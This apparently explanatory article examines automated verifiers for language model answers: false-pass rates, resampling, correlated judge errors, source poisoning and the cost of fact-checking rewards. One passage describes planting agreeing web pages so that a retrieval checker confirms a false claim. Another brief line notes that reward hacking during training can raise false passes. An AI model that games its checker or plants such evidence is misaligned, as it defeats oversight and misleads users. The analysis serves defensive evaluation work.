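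Human labels are imperfect here too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a review of cases in which a model's verdict seemed to conflict with the label. The reviewers judged 68 to be clear model errors and 159 ambiguous, and in other cases they corrected labels that were wrong. Published error rates therefore probably overstate how often good checkers are wrong.

### The arithmetic of a false pass

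A *false pass* is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. The share of false passes among accepted answers depends on the generator as much as on the checker. If *p* is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

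Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table follows 100 answers from generators of different quality.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85.5 | 2 | 98% |
| 60 | 57 | 8 | 88% |
| 20 | 19 | 16 | 54% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 19 | 20% |

The same checker is therefore very reliable on easy questions and nearly useless on the hardest ones, where people need it most. The PHQ-9 has the same problem when few of the people who take it are depressed.

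Reducing false passes helps much more than reducing false rejections. In the row with 20 correct answers, a checker that accepted every correct answer would raise the last figure only from 54% to 56%, while halving *f* would raise it to 70%. With a sound verifier, *f* is zero and every accepted answer meets the specification.

False rejections matter when the generator gets only one attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed an agent that repairs software. Using a language model to filter the agent's single attempt at each problem reduced the share of problems it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected working repairs and the agent had nothing else to submit.

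### Why trying again does not help

A developer might hope to remove false passes by drawing new answers until one passes. If the attempts are independent, this leaves the percentages in the table unchanged. Each accepted answer still comes from the same mix, such as 19 correct answers to 16 wrong ones. If *s* is the chance that an attempt passes, which equals pt + (1 − p)f, Iyengar's formula for up to *n* attempts is

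chance of returning a correct answer = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

For the generator that is right 20% of the time, *s* is 0.35. With one attempt, the system returns a correct answer 19% of the time, a wrong one 16% of the time, and nothing otherwise. With up to ten attempts, both rates nearly triple, to 54% correct and 45% wrong. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good, every extra attempt makes the system worse.

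Real questions also vary in difficulty, which makes answers that pass after several attempts less trustworthy than those that pass early. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. Of the answers that pass on the first attempt, 30% are wrong. Of those that pass only on the fifth, 73% are wrong, because nearly all the questions left by then are hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models that rechecked the solutions underestimated the problem.

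Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. The verifier was each task's original tests, and a much larger hidden set determined whether a program worked. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on one benchmark and 50 on another. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The original tests used only whole numbers, so they wrongly passed a program that converted decimals to whole numbers.

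Weaker models produced a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. For several models, this share was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero. The decline was much more gradual for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

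Iyengar reports an apparently opposite pattern. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a strong model's mistakes are subtler and more likely to pass, but it makes far fewer of them. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. Still, *f* depends on the generator as well as the checker, so developers should measure it again whenever they change the generator. Training on the verdicts also changes the generator, and reward hacking can raise *f*.

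### When generator and checker share their mistakes

An average false-pass rate can also hide the errors that matter most. A checker may catch 80% of wrong answers overall but miss nearly all the mistakes it shares with the generator. As with self-checking, a checker that has learned the same falsehood as the generator will probably confirm it. If it searches the web, it may find the same page that the generator's error came from.

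Adding more judges does little to fix this. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. If their mistakes had been independent, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges, but a third were. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of correct answers to 96% and of wrong answers to 53%.

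On GPQA's science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. The majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. A developer would have to test the judges on a sample of labelled answers to know which case applies.

When the generator, the checker and the test all rely on Wikipedia, its errors are particularly hard to catch. Semnani and colleagues point out that developers use Wikipedia to train language models, to supply passages for retrieval, and to provide the correct answers for tests. If the wrong date for the dukedom of Châtellerault enters all three, the generator writes it, the checker confirms it, and the test counts both as correct. An error rate measured against Wikipedia can't include such mistakes. Finding them requires a source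 that doesn't derive from Wikipedia, such as the document that created the title.

### Planted falsehoods

An honest mistake in a source affects whichever claims depend on it, but an attacker can choose which claim to target. Someone who wants a system to state that Curie taught at Oxford could publish a page that says so in the words a search for the claim would use. For that claim, *f* could be close to 1, even if the checker performs very well on average. The same page could also lead the generator to make the claim and then serve as the checker's evidence for it. Requiring several pages to agree makes a checker safer, but an attacker can publish several pages.

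One defence is to weigh evidence by where it comes from. Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, propose a checker that gives each fact in a knowledge graph a trust weight based on five signals:

- **Signature:** whether a valid digital signature shows who issued the fact and that nobody has altered it.
- **Reputation:** how reliable the source is.
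- **Freshness:** how recent the information is.
- **Completeness:** how fully the record documents the fact's origin.
- **Corroboration:** whether other sources agree.

A language model translates the claim into logic, and the checker compares it with the weighted facts. It returns "verified" or "falsified" only if the evidence is trusted enough, and "indeterminate" if the evidence is weak or conflicting. Developers in regulated fields can use a stricter version that depends on valid signatures.

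An anonymous page about Curie would have no signature and little reputation, so it should not outweigh an established encyclopedia. But an attacker can easily raise freshness and corroboration by producing new pages that agree with one another, so most of the protection has to come from the signature and reputation. Neither would stop an error by a reputable source, since a signature proves only who made a statement.

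Farrugia and Dingli tried the checker on 50 medical claims, using a graph of 98 facts about drugs from nine sources. It verified 30 claims, falsified one and left 19 indeterminate. In a signed review of the manuscript, Wüst called the idea promising but recommended major revisions because the paper claimed more than its tests supported. The experiment had no independent set of correct verdicts, so nobody can tell whether the 30 verified claims were true or whether the checker was right to leave 19 indeterminate. Farrugia and Dingli also didn't compare the checker with and without trust weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the weights help.

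Wüst also objected that the supposedly end-to-end trial skipped the translation step and started from correct logical formulas. The omission matters because, in a separate test, translations scored only 0.48 out of 1 for logical equivalence on claims about drug interactions, compared with 0.85 on a general benchmark. The researchers had assigned the reputation scores by hand, and Wüst asked whether the signatures attributed to bodies such as the World Health Organization were genuine or simulated. The reported results include no test of the system against planted falsehoods.

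### What medical studies measure

Developers can work on these errors only if they measure them, and in medicine most have not. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a scoping review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues published in August 2026, covers 157 studies of health care language models that retrieve evidence before they answer. The table shows how many studies reported each kind of test.

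| Test | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval on its own | 47 | 29.9% |
| Whether the evidence supported the answer (grounding) | 41 | 26.1% |
| Detailed verification against the evidence | 22 | 14.0% |
| Safety, by a formal method | 45 | 28.7% |
| Use in or close to real clinical work | 17 | 10.8% |

Without a separate test of retrieval, a hospital that finds a wrong answer can't easily tell whether to improve the search or the model.

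Many of these studies also did not check their judges. Of the 41 studies that used a language model to grade answers, only 15 reported any measure to control its bias. Of the 94 that used human graders, 26 reported how well the graders agreed. Twenty-seven systems used a graph to help retrieve evidence, but only six studies tested whether the graph had been built correctly.

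## What does such a judge cost to build and run?

Building a knowledge graph takes expert time, and so does testing whether it is correct. Developers who want an evaluator have to build the source, keep it current, and run the checker on every answer. The work of building and updating the source depends mainly on how much of the field is already written down and how fast the field changes, while the work of running the checker grows with the number of answers.

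### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, building the knowledge source was the main obstacle to making an *expert system*, a program that reasoned with rules drawn from specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, had several hundred rules that linked signs such as a bacterium's shape to its likely species. A *knowledge engineer* interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into rules, tested the program on cases, and went back to the specialists when it got one wrong. This was slow because experts cannot state the rules behind many of their judgements. A new rule could also change the effect of old ones. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

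Language models greatly reduce this work when the knowledge is already in print. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) estimates that GPT-4o extracted data from 278 publications at $1.17 each. A person would need 21.6 minutes per publication, which would cost $7.20 at $20 an hour. Over the whole collection, the model saves about $1,680, or 84 hours of pay at that rate. But the $1.17 covers only the model's tokens. If the researchers spent more than 84 hours designing and testing the extraction program, they saved nothing on this collection, although the program would save money on a much larger one.

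Models help less with knowledge that nobody has written down. A language model could now draft the candidate questions for ProKnow, but psychiatrists would still have to decide which ones to ask and in what order. Automatically written verifiers also need answers that someone has labelled right or wrong.

Experts are slow at such labelling, and less reliable than one might expect. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check AI-written research reports in their own fields, where checking a single claim can take hours. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the test claims were unsupported, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the unsupported ones.

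The specialists did much better as auditors. When a model disagreed with the current label, it proposed a new verdict with evidence, and the specialists accepted or rejected the proposal. After four rounds of labelling and auditing, their accuracy was 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again. Still, reviewing a model's evidence seems a better use of an expert's time than searching from scratch.

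### Keeping the source current

XCON, an expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure customers' computers, shows how much work upkeep can take. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve per working day.

A collection of documents is easier to update, because a developer can replace an old guideline with the new edition. Anything derived from the old edition, such as rules, graph entries and labelled examples, is harder to update. A passage can also become wrong without its text changing. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022, every stored passage that gave the "undue burden" standard as current law became outdated, and a legal publisher had to find and mark them all.

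For this reason, DeepFact treats its labels as provisional. Each label has a written rationale that a later model can challenge, and every published score refers to a particular version of the labels. Auditing stops when accuracy on the hidden claims levels off or the budget runs out.

Upkeep also depends on whether the judge's verdicts are used to check answers or to train the generator. If the judge checks each answer before the reader sees it, a correction to the source takes effect immediately, but a generator trained on the old verdicts needs more training.

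Developers who use Wikipedia avoid most of these costs because volunteers write and update it. This is probably one reason so many evaluators in the research rely on it.

### Sixty calls for one answer

A checker that runs one search and one judgement per claim makes two calls for each claim, plus the calls that extract the claims. *VeriFastScore* reports an average of 14 sentences and 23 claims per answer, so VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract claims, 23 searches and 23 judgements. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds.

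The language model accounts for about 80% of that time, but searches can account for most of the cost. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran VeriScore on 50 answers. Checking each answer took an average of 33 searches, 336,000 input tokens and 3,400 output tokens. *FineVerify* (2026) gives prices of $10 per 1,000 searches and, for GPT-5-mini, $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. At these prices, the searches would cost 33 cents per answer and the model calls 9 cents. GPT-5-mini can write a 400-token answer for less than a tenth of a cent, so checking the answer would cost about 500 times as much as writing it.

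*A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) lists search rates per 1,000 requests from $5 for Perplexity's basic service to $35 for Google's Gemini Pro. These services also have a model read the results. Serper, which returns only plain search results, sells credits in bulk at $1 per 1,000, according to *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026). If a search takes one credit, the VeriScore check above would cost about 12 cents instead of 42.

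A stronger model raises the token cost. The fact checker in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, which judges claims about images, uses about 1.3 cents' worth of GPT-5.1 tokens per claim, even at the discounted rate for work that can wait. Thirty claims would cost about 39 cents, not counting searches.

These amounts are small for checking a legal memo but large for training a model. Li and colleagues train on 64 questions per step with eight answers to each, so 100 steps require judging 51,200 answers. Judging them with VeriScore would cost about $21,000 at the higher search price and $6,000 at the lower one. Checking the answers one at a time would take 139 days at the 235 seconds per answer that Li and colleagues measured.

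Formal proofs are much cheaper to check because Lean needs neither searches nor a language model. *VERITAS* (2026) uses Lean's error messages to guide its search for proofs. A full run on 244 theorems cost $1.44 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $2.25 with GPT-6 Luna, which is less than one cent per theorem, including the cost of writing the proofs.

### Making the check faster

Developers can run the calls in parallel or make fewer of them. The table shows the results of each approach. The three tests used different models and hardware, so times are comparable only within a row.

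| Test by | VeriScore, original | Change | New time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 2 minutes | Same calls, in parallel | Under 5 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | 235 seconds | Up to 100 calls at once | 11 seconds |
| *VeriFastScore* | 104 seconds | One model call for the whole answer | 23 seconds |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built the parallel version at Meta for training with a VeriScore reward. It sends all the sentences in one batch and all the claims in another to a pool of 70-billion-parameter models, and runs the web searches without waiting for each to finish. This saves time but very little money, since the number of searches and judgements stays the same. In the test by Li and colleagues, the parallel run used about as many tokens as the slow one.

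VeriFastScore saves both. It searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, then gives a small trained model the whole answer and all the results. Fourteen searches instead of 23 is a reduction of 39%, which matches the reported saving in search costs. (The paper gives the overall speedup as 6.6 times, but its average times imply about 4.5.)

Binary RAR, which reduced hallucination more than a VeriScore reward did in the same experiment, also reads the whole answer at once. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that this lets the checker process two to four times as many answers in the same time, depending on their length. They ran four copies of the 32-billion-parameter checker on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They had saved web pages for each question, so they didn't need to search during training. But if the generator makes a claim that was not in the answer used to find those pages, the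 pages may contain nothing about it, and the claim passes.

Cheap checks are also less suited to difficult claims. DeepFact's checker reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about each. On claims from research reports, it was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, which relies on short search results.

### Counting words instead of checking claims

CorVer (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *Verifiable Rewards Beyond Math and Code*) replaces the checker in training with a count of how often two things appear near each other in Wikipedia. For each sentence the generator writes, a model with half a billion parameters picks out a subject and an object, such as Marie Curie and Warsaw. A program then counts the places in Wikipedia where all the words in the two names occur within 1,000 tokens. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 if there are none, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to nineteen,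 and +0.1 for twenty or more. The generator also gets +2 if its final answer matches the answer key and −1 if it does not, so the reward depends mostly on the key.

Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences from Llama 3.1 8B by hand to test whether the counts predict correctness. Only 24% of the sentences with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of twenty or more. Accuracy rose at each step in between.

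The next table averages results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each trained on a single H100. Accuracy is measured on five sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Training | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.50% |
| CorVer | 1 h 49 min | 35.45% |
| FSPO (entailment model as judge) | 10 h 1 min | 31.97% |
| FoRAG (claims checked against evidence) | 14 h 5 min | 28.76% |
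| KnowRL | 15 h 55 min | 25.64% |
| RLFH (language model as judge) | 18 h 53 min | 28.84% |

CorVer was the fastest and most accurate method, but the comparison is not quite even. The methods trained on different numbers of answers. On Qwen3-8B, for example, FoRAG trained on 400 and CorVer on 4,800. The times for RLFH and KnowRL include waiting for models on remote servers. The test also counts "I don't know" as wrong, which disadvantages KnowRL because its training rewards abstention.

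A separate test on Llama 3.2 3B gives clearer evidence that the counts help. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the model scored 57.8% before training, 59.6% after training without the counts, and 66.2% after training with them.

Still, two names can appear near each other in text that doesn't support the claim being checked. The program discards the relation between the names, so "Curie taught at Oxford" and "Curie never taught at Oxford" get the same count. A bibliography that lists a biography of Curie published by Oxford University Press would raise that count. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the generator correctly wrote that the Philadelphia Flyers beat the Buffalo Sabres in the 1975 Stanley Cup final, but gave the wrong date and game number for the deciding match. The program looked up only the pair "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", whose words appear near each other so often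 that the sentence earned the full +0.1.

The counts work best against invented connections. They flagged a wrong postal code for Ronkonkoma, New York, that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. But they also penalise true facts that Wikipedia rarely mentions, including the 24% of zero-count sentences that were correct. The main reward requires an answer key, so developers can't use CorVer as it stands for biographies or advice.

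### Relying on what the model already knows

Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, do the checking before training. Their method, KLCF, has the untrained generator answer each question eight times. A program extracts the claims and compares them with a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The important supported claims become a checklist for that question. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a second model to judge from memory whether a claim is true.

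Training rewards the generator for covering the checklist without contradicting it and for making claims that the second model rates as true. No step requires a search. Each answer takes 2 seconds to score when many calls run at once, compared with about 11 for FActScore or VeriScore. A training step takes 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 when FActScore provides the reward.

The preparation takes about 20 hours on four H100s, and the training runs on sixteen. After about 20 training steps, the preparation has saved as many chip hours as it used. Li and colleagues describe the prepared data as permanently reusable, even for models of other sizes. That seems optimistic, since they prepared separate data for each of their three model sizes, and facts from July 2025 will go out of date.

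Wikipedia supported 46.8% of the claims in Qwen2.5-14B's biographies before training and 61.2% after, compared with 54.8% after training with a FActScore reward. When training started from a version that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, the model trained with the FActScore reward scored slightly higher (57.6% compared with 55.7%), but its answers covered less.

KLCF's speed comes with several limitations. The generator learns no new facts, because the checklist contains only claims that it already made at least once in eight attempts. The judge also cannot look anything up. On a balanced test, the second model for the 14-billion-parameter generator was wrong about 17% of the time, and the generator is likely to share its mistakes. The second model also learned nothing from claims that Wikipedia could not settle, which made up 32% of the claims in one of the three question sets.

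By the end of training, the second model gave the generator's claims an average truthfulness score of about 0.95, yet outside tests supported only 35% to 70% of them, depending on the questions. The test questions may have been harder than the training ones, but the gap suggests that the judge's scores were far too high.

### Who can afford an expert-built evaluator?

The cost per answer is roughly

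(cost of building + cost of upkeep) / number of answers + cost of one check

Suppose experts build and maintain an evaluator for $200,000 over its lifetime. Their work adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the evaluator checks two million answers, and $100 if it checks two thousand. Large technology companies, legal publishers and hospital chains can therefore afford evaluators that a small clinic or charity cannot. Experts are also likely to build evaluators for common diseases and national law first, because these areas have many users and written guidelines or statutes to start from.

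Rare diseases, local regulations, small languages and skilled trades will probably go without such a judge. They have fewer users to share the cost, fewer experts, and often less written material for a language model to extract knowledge from. Huang and colleagues note that even a slight shift in subject can make a claim much harder for a specialist to verify, so experts from neighbouring fields can't easily fill in. A government or professional body could pay for a judge that everyone in such a field shares, but it would also have to fund the upkeep.

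The cheap methods only partly help these fields. CorVer needs one chip for about two hours, which many university groups can afford. It improved accuracy even on the least popular quarter of subjects in PopQA, by an average of 7 percentage points across six models. The gain on the most popular quarter was 12 points. But a trade or language that Wikipedia barely covers would produce mostly zero counts, so CorVer would penalise true and false sentences alike.
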